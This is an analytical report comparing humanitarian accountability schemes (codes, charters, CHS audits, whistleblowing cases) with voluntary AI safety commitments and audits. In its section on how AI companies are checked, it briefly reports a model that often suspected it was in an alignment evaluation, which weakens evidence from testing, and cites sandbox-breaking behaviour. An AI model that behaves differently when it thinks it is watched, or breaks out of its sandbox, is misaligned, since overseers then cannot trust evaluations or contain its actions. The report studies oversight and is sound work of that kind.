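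Agencies promise only that they "shall endeavour to" do things, and some of the Code's ten articles can conflict. Yet the Code proved useful when someone did check agencies' work against it. Britain's Disasters Emergency Committee, through which large charities raise money together, had evaluators judge the response to the 2001 Gujarat earthquake against the Code, and one reported that it was "a more effective and challenging tool than they had expected".

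The IFRC kept the list of signatories but had no mandate to remove anyone from it, and there were no minimum requirements for joining. Meanwhile, the European Commission's humanitarian office made signing a condition of its funding. Signing was free and helped an agency qualify for European money, which in club theory is a very strong incentive to free-ride. No one routinely monitored signatories, so it is unknown how many did.

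The signatories Hilhorst consulted broadly agreed that the Code's articles should be binding, that agencies should have to report on themselves, and that aid recipients should be able to use the Code to complain. An agency that signs the Code today still takes on none of those duties.

### The INGO Accountability Charter

Oxfam also belonged to a stronger club in 2011, the INGO Accountability Charter. Its members pay between €1,000 and €25,000 a year, depending on income, and report annually on 36 facts about the organisation and 20 performance indicators. A panel of independent experts reviews the reports, and the Charter publishes them with the panel's comments. The Charter can also expel members, which is unusual for a worldwide scheme. Tremblay Boire and her co-authors found that clubs with global membership were less likely to punish violators than regional or national ones.

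For *The Regulation of International NGOs*, Crack (2017) interviewed 26 people about the Charter in 2014. Sixteen worked for 11 of its then 18 full members, and the other ten had helped to run it. Their answers support parts of both theories. Thirteen of the sixteen NGO staff admitted that their organisations had joined partly to ward off criticism from donors, journalists or political opponents. But no major donor required membership, no interviewee suggested that it had protected or raised funding, and interviewees generally acknowledged that outsiders rarely opened the reports. In terms of club theory, the members kept paying for a signal that hardly anyone received.

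Crack thinks shared norms help to explain this. Thirteen of the sixteen said learning from other members was among the most valuable benefits, and six credited the panel's feedback with real improvements. One said the feedback had made it urgent to set up an anonymous whistleblowing system, which the organisation would otherwise have got round to eventually. The system was running within two years.

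Three others doubted that the feedback had led to any meaningful change, and one asked, "if only four people have read this, does this even remotely mean accountability?" Staff from campaigning groups such as Amnesty International and Greenpeace complained that the discussion assumed members deliver services and depend on large donors, when their own organisations do neither.

Crack's interviewees were the people closest to the Charter, and they had an interest in presenting their organisations well. Their testimony is good evidence that a club can keep members without rewarding them financially. It is much weaker evidence that membership changes conduct far from headquarters, because the panel judges members' own reports, and the Charter had no one in Haiti who could have contradicted Oxfam's report.

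On club theory's three measures, the main commitments in both sectors compare like this:

| Commitment | Cost of entry | Monitoring | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Conduct, 1994 | Signature | None | None |
| INGO Accountability Charter | Yearly fee and report | Expert panel reads members' reports | Expulsion |
| CHS certification | Passing an audit | Outside auditor visits programmes | Loss of certificate |
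| White House commitments, 2023 | Signature | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Signature and a published framework | None, though anyone can see whether a framework exists | None |
| White House accord, 2026 | Auditor, safety team and board committee | Auditor of the company's choosing | None announced |

### How companies scored on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues carried out the fullest test so far of a voluntary AI commitment. They split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the commitments' own wording, and scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which had joined in July 2024. A company earned a point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and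 the whole team settled the rest. The team attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. Average scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
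| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals a copy can run the model. The two averages for securing them come from the same study and differ only because Palantir's score is zero in the introduction but full marks in the table of scores. Either way, most companies scored zero. The high figure at the top of the table is somewhat inflated because companies that make neither audio nor images received those points automatically. The average among the eight companies that do was 84%.

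Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the dangers the commitments list, and only those two showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Companies seem to have done best where a commitment matched something they already had a commercial reason to do. The study cannot establish how much they did because of the commitments, since it has no record of what they would have done otherwise.

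The scores measure public evidence, so a company may do more than its score suggests. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the signatories never promised to publish proof, and describing how they guard model weights might help someone steal them. Anthropic lost a point because its policy covered tools for managing access without specifically mentioning access to weights. The scores can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

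The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that shares safety practices. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. Deloffre might explain the gap as companies learning from each other, and Gugerty and Prakash might explain it as careful companies identifying themselves by joining. Size and experience could also explain it. The first seven companies to sign also scored higher than the eight that followed two months later, 69% against 45%. The researchers suspect that the early group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

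The researchers are blunter about the design of the commitments, noting that nobody created a mechanism to monitor whether companies kept their word or to tell the public. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as completion, fit the duties to each company's line of business, and require a public progress report, for example after six months. Fitting the duties to the company matters because a promise to secure model weights means little from a company that hardly develops models. The campaigners made a similar complaint about the INGO Charter.

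### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments included one duty that anyone could check online. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, records that four companies joined the original sixteen. METR's list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows published frameworks for twelve of the twenty. Of the other eight, six had none (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu), IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

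*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight failures, including IBM and Samsung. By that count, 60% of signatories kept the promise. The deadline may have helped, since more than half of the frameworks that the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted appeared in 2025. A forecaster could reasonably start from 60% for a duty that takes little effort, has a deadline and is publicly visible, and should go lower for one that takes more effort or is hidden.

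Publishing a framework is much easier than writing a good one. The companies also promised at Seoul to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", but they choose those thresholds themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that copied every best practice its rivals had adopted would score only 54%, three times the median.

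There is even less evidence that companies follow their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rated two of five published frameworks as substantially implemented, based on the companies' own survey answers. It rated one as in progress and could not determine the status of the other two. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that by July 2026 the leading Western developers had published fuller frameworks, though some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who makes decisions. American and European legal deadlines were approaching by then, so the improvement cannot be credited to voluntary promises alone.

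### Whether loose wording can be tightened later

People who draft commitments often defend loose wording by arguing that it will get everyone to sign and can be tightened later. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presented the September 2026 accord this way, telling reporters "this is a start", as Duball reported.

The aid record supports the first half of the argument. The 1994 Code attracted 304 signatories in a decade, while the more demanding INGO Charter had 19 full members when Crack published her study. The comparison exaggerates the effect because only international organisations can join the Charter, but the difference is in the direction club theory predicts.

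Agencies also wrote stricter texts, but they did so without tightening the Code itself, and the Code's signatories were free to ignore the new texts. It took thirteen years after the Code for HAP to produce its first auditable standard, and twenty for the CHS to bar agencies from claiming compliance without outside verification. Deloffre's work suggests that agencies and donors needed the early years to agree on what accountability meant. It is impossible to know whether a strict text in 1994 would have saved a decade or found no signatories.

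AI companies have moved faster. They went from commitments with no monitoring to a promise of outside audits in just over three years, and the accord gained deadlines about two months after they signed it. Stan reported that the deadlines came out of a meeting with the administration's AI task force, so the government was still pressing the companies after the signing. But only five of the sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments also signed the stricter accord, and xAI was its sixth signatory. Adobe's absence matters little because it is not racing to build the most powerful general-purpose models, but the absence of Microsoft and Amazon is more serious.

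Later promises are not always more specific, either. In the same week that the White House published its deadlines, several leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, endorsed the Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III. The principles' aim is "a human-centred approach to the development and application" of AI (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*), and an outsider would struggle to prove that a company had failed to take that approach.

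The INGO Charter tightened its rules after members had joined. It adopted a more rigorous reporting framework in 2010 and later made a complaints mechanism a condition of membership. It could do this because it had the power to expel members who refused. It also reduced the work of complying by capping reports at 40 pages and letting members with a good enough record report in full only every second year.

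Hilhorst similarly proposed keeping the Code's broad wording and adding a body to regulate the signatories. She wanted the wording to stay broad because aid in the middle of an ethnic conflict calls for different choices from aid in a calm refugee camp. For example, the 60-day committee in the rewritten seventh principle would be reasonable in the camp but possibly dangerous in the conflict. Wang and colleagues suggest a compatible format for AI, with general goals in the main text and precise requirements in an appendix.

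A drafter who has to accept loose wording can therefore still ask for a date for the first revision, a body with the power to make it, and a rule removing signatories who reject the new terms. The history of the 1994 Code suggests that, without these provisions, any stricter rules will appear in a separate document that many of the original signatories will not sign.

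## Checking whether signatories comply

An agency that promises to set up a committee within 60 days can miss the deadline without anyone outside the camp finding out. If someone does check, the findings may depend on whether that person works for the agency. The Core Humanitarian Standard provides unusually good evidence on this because some agencies score themselves and others use outside auditors, but both groups are scored against the same requirements.

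### The three CHS routes

The 2014 edition of the CHS has 62 indicators, 36 on what staff do and 26 on the policies and systems behind their work. Whoever checks compliance scores each indicator from 0 to 4, using a grid that CHS Alliance and the auditors share.

| Score | What it means | Effect in a certification audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A weakness so serious that the agency cannot meet the commitment | No certificate, or immediate suspension |
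| 1 | Some effort, but not systematic | The agency must correct the weakness by a deadline |
| 2 | Systematic effort, with some key points missing | A remark in the report; the agency still conforms |
| 3 | Requirement met throughout the organisation | Full conformity |
| 4 | Exemplary work that goes beyond the requirement | None |

In a self-assessment, the agency gathers all the evidence. It surveys a sample of its staff on the 36 actions. It also surveys partner organisations and communities. An internal task force reviews the agency's policies against the other 26 indicators. One employee writes up the results with an improvement plan, and senior managers approve them. The agency owns the results and repeats the assessment every two years.

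Agencies that belong to the CHS Alliance also receive a letter and a stamp, which confirm only that they completed the process. The Alliance's *CHS Quality Assurance Verification Scheme* (2022) attaches a disclaimer to the stamp that the Alliance "is unable to endorse the organisation's current or future capacity", its performance against the standard or the quality of its programmes. A donor who sees the stamp on a website might easily mistake it for such an endorsement.

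HQAI normally sends at least two auditors for independent verification and certification. Before deciding on a score, they check the agency's documents against what they see on site and interviews with staff, partner organisations and people in the community. According to HQAI's *FAQ*, the full report behind the public summary is confidential.

Each agency decides which parts of its work the auditors examine. Save the Children, CARE and Plan International have submitted only their humanitarian work to independent verification, leaving out their long-term development programmes. HQAI's *Audit Reports* shows that World Vision's verification is narrower, covering only its large-scale emergency responses. Oxfam, whose safeguards failed in Haiti, now holds a full certificate that runs until December 2028.

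The two kinds of audit collect evidence in almost the same way but differ in what happens afterwards. An independently verified agency has three years to eliminate its most serious weaknesses and must report on progress after 18 months. A certified agency has a follow-up audit every year. It loses its certificate if it scores a single zero, and it can also lose it by failing to correct a lesser weakness on time, because HQAI treats a missed correction deadline as a major failure. The rules were stricter until April 2022, when the CHS Alliance shortened the audit cycle from four years to three and dropped the second full audit that used to take place halfway through.

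HQAI does use its power to suspend certificates. In October 2018 it suspended that of CAFOD, the Catholic aid agency for England and Wales, after auditors reviewed programmes in Ethiopia and Kenya and gave it zero for handling complaints. They found that the route for complaining about the charity had until recently been "effectively non-functional", according to Civil Society's *Cafod suspended from scheme which monitors abuse by aid workers* (2018). CAFOD (2019) announced the following February that it had improved how it recorded complaints and that HQAI had reinstated the certificate.

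Auditors had examined CAFOD in 2015 and 2017. Either its complaints system deteriorated after those audits, or the auditors did not treat the weakness as disqualifying. The Catholic Herald reported that HQAI called suspensions "common practice" and complaints "the weak point across the sector".

Agencies can appeal the loss of a certificate. ACT Alliance, a network of church-based agencies, appealed within two weeks of losing its certificate in August 2023, and HQAI's complaints board reviewed the documents from both sides, according to HQAI's *Lessons Learned from ACT Alliance Appeal*. The network is certified again. Of the roughly 85 bodies on HQAI's public list, three have a suspended, withdrawn or cancelled certificate and two others are no longer on the register of independently verified agencies. The list does not give reasons, so some of the five may have left by choice.

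### How self-scores compare with auditors' scores

The *HQAI & CHS Alliance Impact Study* (2024) compared self-assessed scores with auditors' scores. It used self-assessments from 104 organisations and 89 audit reports on 43 others (26 certified and 17 independently verified). On average, the self-assessed organisations scored higher on every commitment except the one on learning and improvement. The table shows how far the auditors' first scores fell below the self-assessed ones.

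| First audit | All nine commitments | Complaint handling | Accountability to affected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent verification (17 organisations) | 20% | 39% | 26% |
| Certification (26 organisations) | 10% | 25% | 15% |

The last column is an index that the researchers built from indicators on informing people, involving them in decisions and dealing with their complaints.

The captions to the researchers' graphs give these percentages as shares of the self-assessed score, although the text says self-assessed scores were "20% higher", which would normally mean 20% of the auditors' score. The arithmetic supports the captions. Self-assessed agencies averaged 2.6 on accountability to affected people, and the researchers report an average below 2 at first verification audits. Taking 26% off 2.6 gives about 1.9, which fits, whereas dividing 2.6 by 1.26 gives about 2.1. With the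 auditors' score as the base, self-assessed agencies scored about 25% higher overall than those at their first verification audit, and about 64% higher on complaints.

An agency must score at least 2 to conform to the standard. Agencies that assessed themselves scored 2.6 on average, so a typical one could believe it was treating affected people as the standard requires. Agencies at their first verification audit averaged 1.9, just below the threshold.

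The researchers put the combined gap between self-assessments and all first audits at 10.5%, which is inconsistent with their separate figures. The gap was 10% for the 26 certified agencies and 20% for the 17 verified ones, so the average should be about 14%. The separate figures are safer to use.

It is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from agencies overrating themselves. Different organisations chose self-assessment and audit, so the study never compares the two for the same agency. The scales also differed. Staff rated their own agency from "very poorly" to "outstandingly", while auditors used definitions of conformity. The researchers based the self-assessed scores only on staff answers and the review of policies, leaving out the community and partner surveys, whereas auditors did listen to communities and partners. Part of the gap may therefore come from whom the assessors asked.

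Staff know whether their agency has a complaints line, but they may not know whether people in the camp have been told about it or can use it safely. If staff overrate their agency mainly because they lack information, the gap between self-assessed and audited scores should be widest on complaints, as the researchers found. Self-assessed agencies also gave themselves nearly the same score for accountability to affected people (2.6), to their own staff and managers (2.7) and to partners (2.7), while auditors found clear differences between the three. Self-assessments did rank complaints last among the nine commitments, so they identified the right weakness but understated it.

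The results for national organisations are more ambiguous. In self-assessments, they scored themselves 21% higher than international organisations did. The researchers suggest that national organisations may have closer ties to communities or understand them better. If so, auditors should also have scored them higher, but they gave both groups similar scores. However, only eight of the 43 audited organisations were national, so the audits could have missed a real difference.

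A better test would compare an agency's self-assessment with an audit of the same agency in the same month. HQAI asks every agency to complete a short self-assessment before its audit, so it may already have both sets of scores. Until someone publishes them, the study is fairly strong evidence that agencies score themselves too high, but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

Agencies can be certified despite poor scores. Among those that obtained a certificate, the average score for complaint handling at the first audit was below 2. Only a 0 blocks certification, while a 1 requires a correction. An agency could therefore announce that it complied with the standard while its complaints system did not yet conform.

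### Whether audits improve agencies

Part of the case for audits is that average scores rose on all nine commitments from each audit to the next. Between the first and mid-term audits, scores rose 10% for independently verified agencies and 4% for certified agencies. By their third full audit, certified agencies scored nearly as high as self-assessed agencies had rated themselves on their first attempt.

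HQAI's later analysis, *Improvement of audit scores*, followed 12 organisations from their first audit to their renewal three years later. Their scores rose by an average of 13%, and by 14.5% on a set of safeguarding indicators. Complaint handling rose most, by 22%, but only from an average of 1.6 to about 1.95, which is still around the lowest score that counts as conforming. Coordination with other agencies, already at 2.7, rose by 6%.

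The people reporting these gains have an interest in them. HQAI sells audits, and the CHS Alliance promotes the scheme. An HQAI auditor, HQAI's quality assurance officer and an independent statistician wrote the 2024 study. The figures may still be right, and the researchers list several weaknesses in their study. But auditors who return to an agency can see its earlier report and may expect progress, and nobody unaware of that report scored the same evidence.

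The averages also cover a shrinking group. The certified agencies supplied 26 first audits, 24 mid-term audits and 13 renewals, and only nine of the 17 independently verified agencies had reached a mid-term audit. If the weaker agencies had dropped out, the average would have risen even if the others had not changed. The analysis of 12 organisations is better here because it compares the same agencies at both dates, but it can include only those that stayed for a renewal.

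Some of the apparent progress could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose two agencies both deserve a 2.0. Auditors can visit only a few of each agency's programmes, and they happen to see weak ones at the first, which scores 1.7, and strong ones at the second, which scores 2.3. Three years later they visit different programmes and both agencies score 2.0. Neither agency has changed, but the first seems to have improved by 18% and the second to have slipped.

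This could explain why verified agencies gained more than certified ones. Agencies with a zero can enter independent verification but cannot be certified, so the verified group probably contains more agencies whose first score was unluckily low. It cannot easily explain why certified agencies improved at all, because they had to do well at the first audit and chance alone should have pulled their later scores down. Complaint handling also had the lowest average score, 1.94, across 95 organisations in CHS Alliance's *Humanitarian Accountability Report 2022 Executive Summary* (2022), so the low first score for complaints was not a fluke.

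A bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody tracked similar unaudited agencies. The 2024 study found a statistically significant link between scores and the number of audit cycles an agency had completed, and concluded that successive audits drive improvement. But other events between audits could also have raised scores. After the Oxfam scandal of 2018, for example, much of the sector faced pressure to strengthen safeguarding, and unaudited agencies may have improved just as quickly.

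HQAI could test this fairly cheaply. It has a fund that pays up to 90% of the cost of an audit for agencies that cannot afford one. At least once, the fund ran out of money and an applicant was asked to wait a year. If suitable applicants were chosen by lottery, an assessor could compare the audited agencies with similar agencies still waiting.

Even a well-designed trial of this kind would measure procedures. An agency can raise its complaints score by telling people how to complain, training staff to log what they hear, and replying on time. People who trust the new system may then report more abuse, so the number of recorded cases can rise while the true number falls or stays the same. HQAI answers "no, but…" to the question of whether certification guarantees that an agency is free of wrongdoing, and argues that good systems make wrongdoing less likely and easier to discover.

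The 2024 figures come from an interim report. The researchers planned to add a survey, interviews and an analysis of safeguarding scores, and to publish a final version around June 2024 if they had the money. The survey was meant to measure how committed each agency's managers were, which could explain the rising scores just as well as the audits. For now, the figures show at most that agencies that keep submitting to audits tend to score better, and that the audits are probably part of the reason.

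### Who submits to an audit, and who pays for it

By December 2025, 491 organisations had endorsed the CHS. CHS Alliance's *Accountability in Action Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 194 that had completed some form of verification: 112 had assessed themselves, 35 were independently verified and 47 were certified. Even if all 82 organisations with outside audits had endorsed the standard, they would make up only about one in six endorsers. This is probably the most useful base rate in the aid record for what share of a voluntary standard's supporters will let an outsider check them.

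Participation has grown, though slowly for a scheme that began in 2016. By late 2022, 133 organisations had taken part, some by more than one route, completing 98 self-assessments, 29 independent verifications and 22 certifications. The total had reached 171 by the end of 2024, according to CHS Alliance's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Certifications rose from 39 to 47 in 2025, a year of steep cuts in aid budgets. By then, more donors were accepting certificates, which gave agencies a financial reason to get certified.

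The 2022 figures come from *Improving the Accessibility of CHS Verification Scheme for National Actors* (Schenkenberg van Mierop, Baudot Queguiner and colleagues, 2023), a review that the CHS Alliance commissioned from the research group HERE-Geneva. The review drew on 38 interviews and a survey with 157 respondents. It also found that only 77 of the Alliance's 170 members had completed any form of verification, although full members must do so within two years of joining. Some members had joined recently and 56 were in the middle of a self-assessment, so those without a completed verification were not necessarily breaking the rule. Still, the figure shows that a membership rule can take years to produce results, even when members may satisfy it by assessing themselves.

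Cost was one of the main obstacles to outside audits. An audit cost between 25,000 and 75,000 Swiss francs, depending on the agency's size and complexity, more than most local organisations could afford. Audits also took staff time, and one interviewee described spending "six long months uploading long lists of documents". Agencies also worried about publicising their weaknesses, and many were already undergoing audits for their donors. Several international agencies admitted that they had agreed to an outside audit only because a donor or a consortium required it.

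HQAI is the only organisation the CHS Alliance currently permits to carry out these audits. Its prices are high, but its fees still did not cover its costs when Schenkenberg van Mierop and colleagues wrote their review. The accounting firm KPMG (2019) had already warned that certification would depend on continued donor funding and on more agencies wanting it.

Having only one auditor also has an advantage, because an agency that fears a bad result cannot shop around for a more lenient firm. An accreditation body checks HQAI itself every year. Some people interviewed for the review wanted to accept less rigour in exchange for wider use, by training national auditors, having agencies review each other, or letting donors check the CHS as part of their own inspections.

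The scheme has since moved some way towards them. HQAI announced lower prices from 2025, and in 2026 the CHS Alliance is introducing a cheaper option in which an outsider validates an agency's self-assessment. If it works, it should narrow the gap between self-scores and auditors' scores at a fraction of the cost, though by how much will depend on whether the outsider visits programmes or only reads the agency's paperwork. However, the 2024 study found no link between auditors' scores and whether the auditors had worked remotely or how many community members they had interviewed. The researchers caution that these practices may have varied too little between audits to show a link.

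The most serious gap in coverage is among the largest humanitarian organisations. They have still not verified themselves against the CHS, according to CHS Alliance's *Humanitarian Accountability Report 2026* (2026). In earlier data, the main absentees were UN agencies. Schenkenberg van Mierop and colleagues found that none had formally used any of the three routes, although UNICEF had HQAI compare its work with the standard once, in 2019. Yet UNICEF, the World Food Programme and the UN refugee agency together received nearly half of all humanitarian funding. The scheme therefore covers a smaller share of humanitarian funding than of organisations.

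Large UN agencies have less need than a small charity to prove their reliability, since governments fund them anyway. Club theory would predict that the organisations with the least to gain from a good reputation will be the last to pay to earn one. Some interviewees thought the UN was reluctant to use a standard it had not developed, and others suspected that its agencies feared failing, but there is little evidence for either explanation.

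### How AI companies are checked in 2026

AI companies do much of their own checking. When a company releases an important model, it usually publishes a system card, a document describing the model's capabilities, the tests the company ran and its conclusions about the risks. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

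Self-assessment can go against the company. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in internal safety tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Outsiders can learn about such decisions, but they cannot easily find out how often a company saw a similar result and released the model anyway.

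Outside evaluators examine some models too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute reported that in 96% of cases the model considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Good behaviour under those conditions is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary use. Aid auditors face a milder version of this problem, because agencies know when an audit is coming.

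Public money pays for the institute. METR, a non-profit that tests models, has relied on donations and free access to models instead of fees from the companies it evaluates. This removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator that needs a company's permission still has a reason to avoid losing it. The company can usually decide which version outsiders see, how long they have and which internal records they may read. In the European Union, however, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models itself since August 2026, as The Next Web explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

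System cards and tests by outside evaluators don't establish whether a company has kept all its promises. Wang and colleagues tried to check this for the 2023 White House commitments, but had only public documents. The auditors that six companies have promised to hire by 31 December 2026 should see more. But those auditors have no common standard like the CHS to apply, so two companies could pass while meeting very different requirements.

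Two proposals, neither of which is law, would strengthen outside checks on AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a law requiring outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make those evaluators government employees or appointees, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

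An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any US state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Aid agencies have had voluntary audits since 2007 without any comparable requirement. The accord's auditors will have about a year to work before the Illinois requirement begins, and their work in that year could easily shape what companies and officials come to consider a normal audit.

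### Which findings apply to AI audits

Like humanitarian organisations, AI companies are likely to rate themselves more generously than outsiders would. The 20% figure is unlikely to carry over, because it comes from staff surveys on a four-point scale, whereas a system card contains many test results that an outsider could reproduce if the company allowed it. Companies' self-assessments are probably more reliable for those results than for judgements such as whether a safeguard is adequate or a remaining risk is acceptable, so an auditor with limited time should start with the judgements.

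The aid scores diverged most on complaint handling, where CHS auditors found more fault partly because they asked people outside the agency. An AI auditor who only reads policies and interviews employees will repeat the company's self-assessment. To avoid this, the auditor could submit reports of harm as an ordinary user would, or ask outside researchers what happened after they warned the company about a flaw.

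The cost of audits should matter much less for AI companies than for charities. A fee of 75,000 francs can rule out an audit for a local charity, but the companies building frontier models could easily pay many times that. Their reasons for refusing are more likely to be concerns about trade secrets, security and delay. A subsidy fund would not help with those, but secure rooms for reading documents, strict confidentiality rules and fixed time limits might.

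The uptake rate is harder to apply to AI companies. One in six is a reasonable starting point for a commitment that leaves outside audits optional, but the accord requires one from every signatory, so the forecast for those six companies should be much higher, at least for hiring an auditor. The absence of the largest aid organisations is a more useful warning, because a voluntary scheme can recruit members for years and still miss most of the activity that worries people. For instance, the accord's audits will not cover Microsoft or Amazon.

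Repeated audits may well improve AI companies' procedures, as they seem to have improved those of aid agencies, but AI companies would need to be checked more often. Yearly audits make sense for an aid agency's complaints system because it changes slowly, whereas an AI company may release several major models in a year. A better rule would require a check before each major release and use the annual audit for the company's wider systems, such as its security and its treatment of staff who raise concerns.

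The accord also doesn't require public audit summaries, which are part of the CHS scheme and cost almost nothing. Because HQAI publishes a summary of every audit, anyone could find out in 2018 that CAFOD had scored zero on complaints. The accord's auditors will report to a committee of the company's board, so an AI company that receives a similar result could keep it private unless a later version of the accord requires a public summary.

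## Protecting staff who report

An auditor spends days or weeks with an organisation, while its staff are there all year. In Haiti, Oxfam's internal auditors and an accountability team both missed the abuse, and an investigation began only after a senior employee reported it. That employee was a whistleblower, a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing internally or to outsiders.

Reporting wrongdoing involves up to six steps. A worker has to notice the wrongdoing, decide to speak and choose a channel. The organisation then has to respond. If it doesn't, the worker can go to a regulator, a funder or the press. The last step is what happens to the worker afterwards, which colleagues will remember when they have something to report.

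### Where reports failed in aid agencies

Aid workers often noticed the abuse. Journalists told British MPs that sex in exchange for jobs appeared to be an "open secret" among aid staff in the city of Beni during the Ebola outbreak in Congo. Drivers for the World Health Organization described driving women to hotels in marked vehicles. The International Development Committee's *Progress on tackling the sexual exploitation and abuse of aid beneficiaries* (2021) reports that people had raised concerns at a national taskforce meeting by February 2019, 19 months before the press published the women's accounts.

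Staff who notice abuse can have good reasons to keep quiet. Many have short contracts, and the manager they would accuse may decide whether to renew them. Helen Evans, Oxfam GB's former head of safeguarding, and Asmita Naik, co-author of the 2002 report on West Africa, discussed these pressures in the International Development Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). Naik said that even staff on longer contracts fear missing a promotion or getting an unwanted posting, and that some people had been sued for defamation even though their reports had led to convictions.

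Publicity can change this calculation. In the eleven days after The Times published the Haiti story, Oxfam GB received about 26 reports, some about incidents that people had not reported when they happened. Mark Goldring, then its chief executive, gave that figure at a February hearing, published as the International Development Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018).

The most obvious person for a worker to report abuse to is their own manager, who may be the abuser. In Haiti, the 2010 allegations went no further than a country director who was himself paying for sex. Evans described an earlier case in which a woman lost her job after complaining of an assault, and the person who had assaulted her gave her the notice.

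A report that reaches headquarters still needs a competent investigator. Evans said agencies relied on human resources and counter-fraud staff, who lacked the specialist skills to gather evidence of sexual abuse. One of the four investigators Oxfam sent to Haiti in 2011 later went to prison for fraud. Goldring argued that this did not undermine the investigation, because the head of internal audit had led the team.

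### Helen Evans at Oxfam

Evans became head of safeguarding in 2012, the year after the Haiti investigation. She set up a network of trusted contacts in Oxfam's country programmes and handed out confidential surveys at training sessions. The answers showed that staff formally reported only part of what they knew. Reports rose from 12 in her first year to 19 and then 39, which she attributed to people coming forward more often. Safeguarding had the equivalent of 1.4 full-time staff, while counter-fraud had five.

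In December 2014 Evans brought the leadership team a report with concerns about violence or abuse in programmes in three African countries, and asked to discuss it in person. Goldring referred her to the programmes director, who followed up on the report and arranged visits to the programmes. The leadership team said it would discuss the report once she had an action plan, but did not do so at the time. She also went to the trustees. She told MPs that when she asked for more staff, she was told money was tight.

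Evans then went outside Oxfam, contacting the Charity Commission in June and August 2015, according to a statement by the Labour politician Kate Osamor quoted by Civil Society. She also approached the government through her MP. She left Oxfam the same year. The Commission did not interview her or ask her any questions, and she was astounded that it showed "such a lack of curiosity". When she went back after a newspaper article in late 2017, well-prepared investigators interviewed her. She took her account to Channel 4 in February 2018.

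Goldring told MPs he believed Oxfam had passed on the specific incidents it was supposed to report to the Commission. He conceded that Oxfam had not taken Evans's warning about her overstretched team seriously enough, and had responded "gradually rather than dramatically". He said Oxfam had increased the team's resources during 2015. In the timeline Oxfam GB gave MPs, the first increase came that December, a year after her report. Evans said the six-person team Oxfam was assembling in 2018 was what she had asked for in 2015. The Commission's 2019 findings on safeguarding resources supported her.

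Few whistleblowers are as well placed as Evans was. Finding abuse was her job, and she had access to the chief executive, the trustees and a regulator. Her main complaint to MPs was that the people she reported to did too little with what she told them. Most whistleblowing policies emphasise a rule against retaliation, but such a rule would not have given her more staff. A policy also needs to specify who must answer a report and by when.

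### Asmita Naik and the West Africa report

Naik worked on the West Africa study for the UN refugee agency, UNHCR. She told MPs that after her team passed on its allegations, managers held no meeting for the first two weeks, and that their later meetings achieved nothing. UNHCR handled the matter alone for about three months, until the press learned of it in February 2002. She also tried to raise it with the British aid ministry, DFID, without success.

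Naik had published a fuller account in the Humanitarian Practice Network's *The West Africa sex scandal*. She wrote that senior UNHCR managers had received reports of sexual exploitation by aid workers since 1997. In May 2002 Ruud Lubbers, the agency's head, told CNN that "we hardly find concrete evidence". UNHCR's staff association complained that his remarks implied that people should not believe the women and girls. Naik found that nobody had faced criminal prosecution and that no senior manager had been held accountable for ignoring the earlier warnings.

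Naik was defending her own work, although the UN investigation that followed confirmed some abuse. Her report had lasting effects. UNHCR set up an investigations unit, agencies adopted codes of conduct, and the number of complaints rose. The victims she had interviewed got almost nothing from these reforms.

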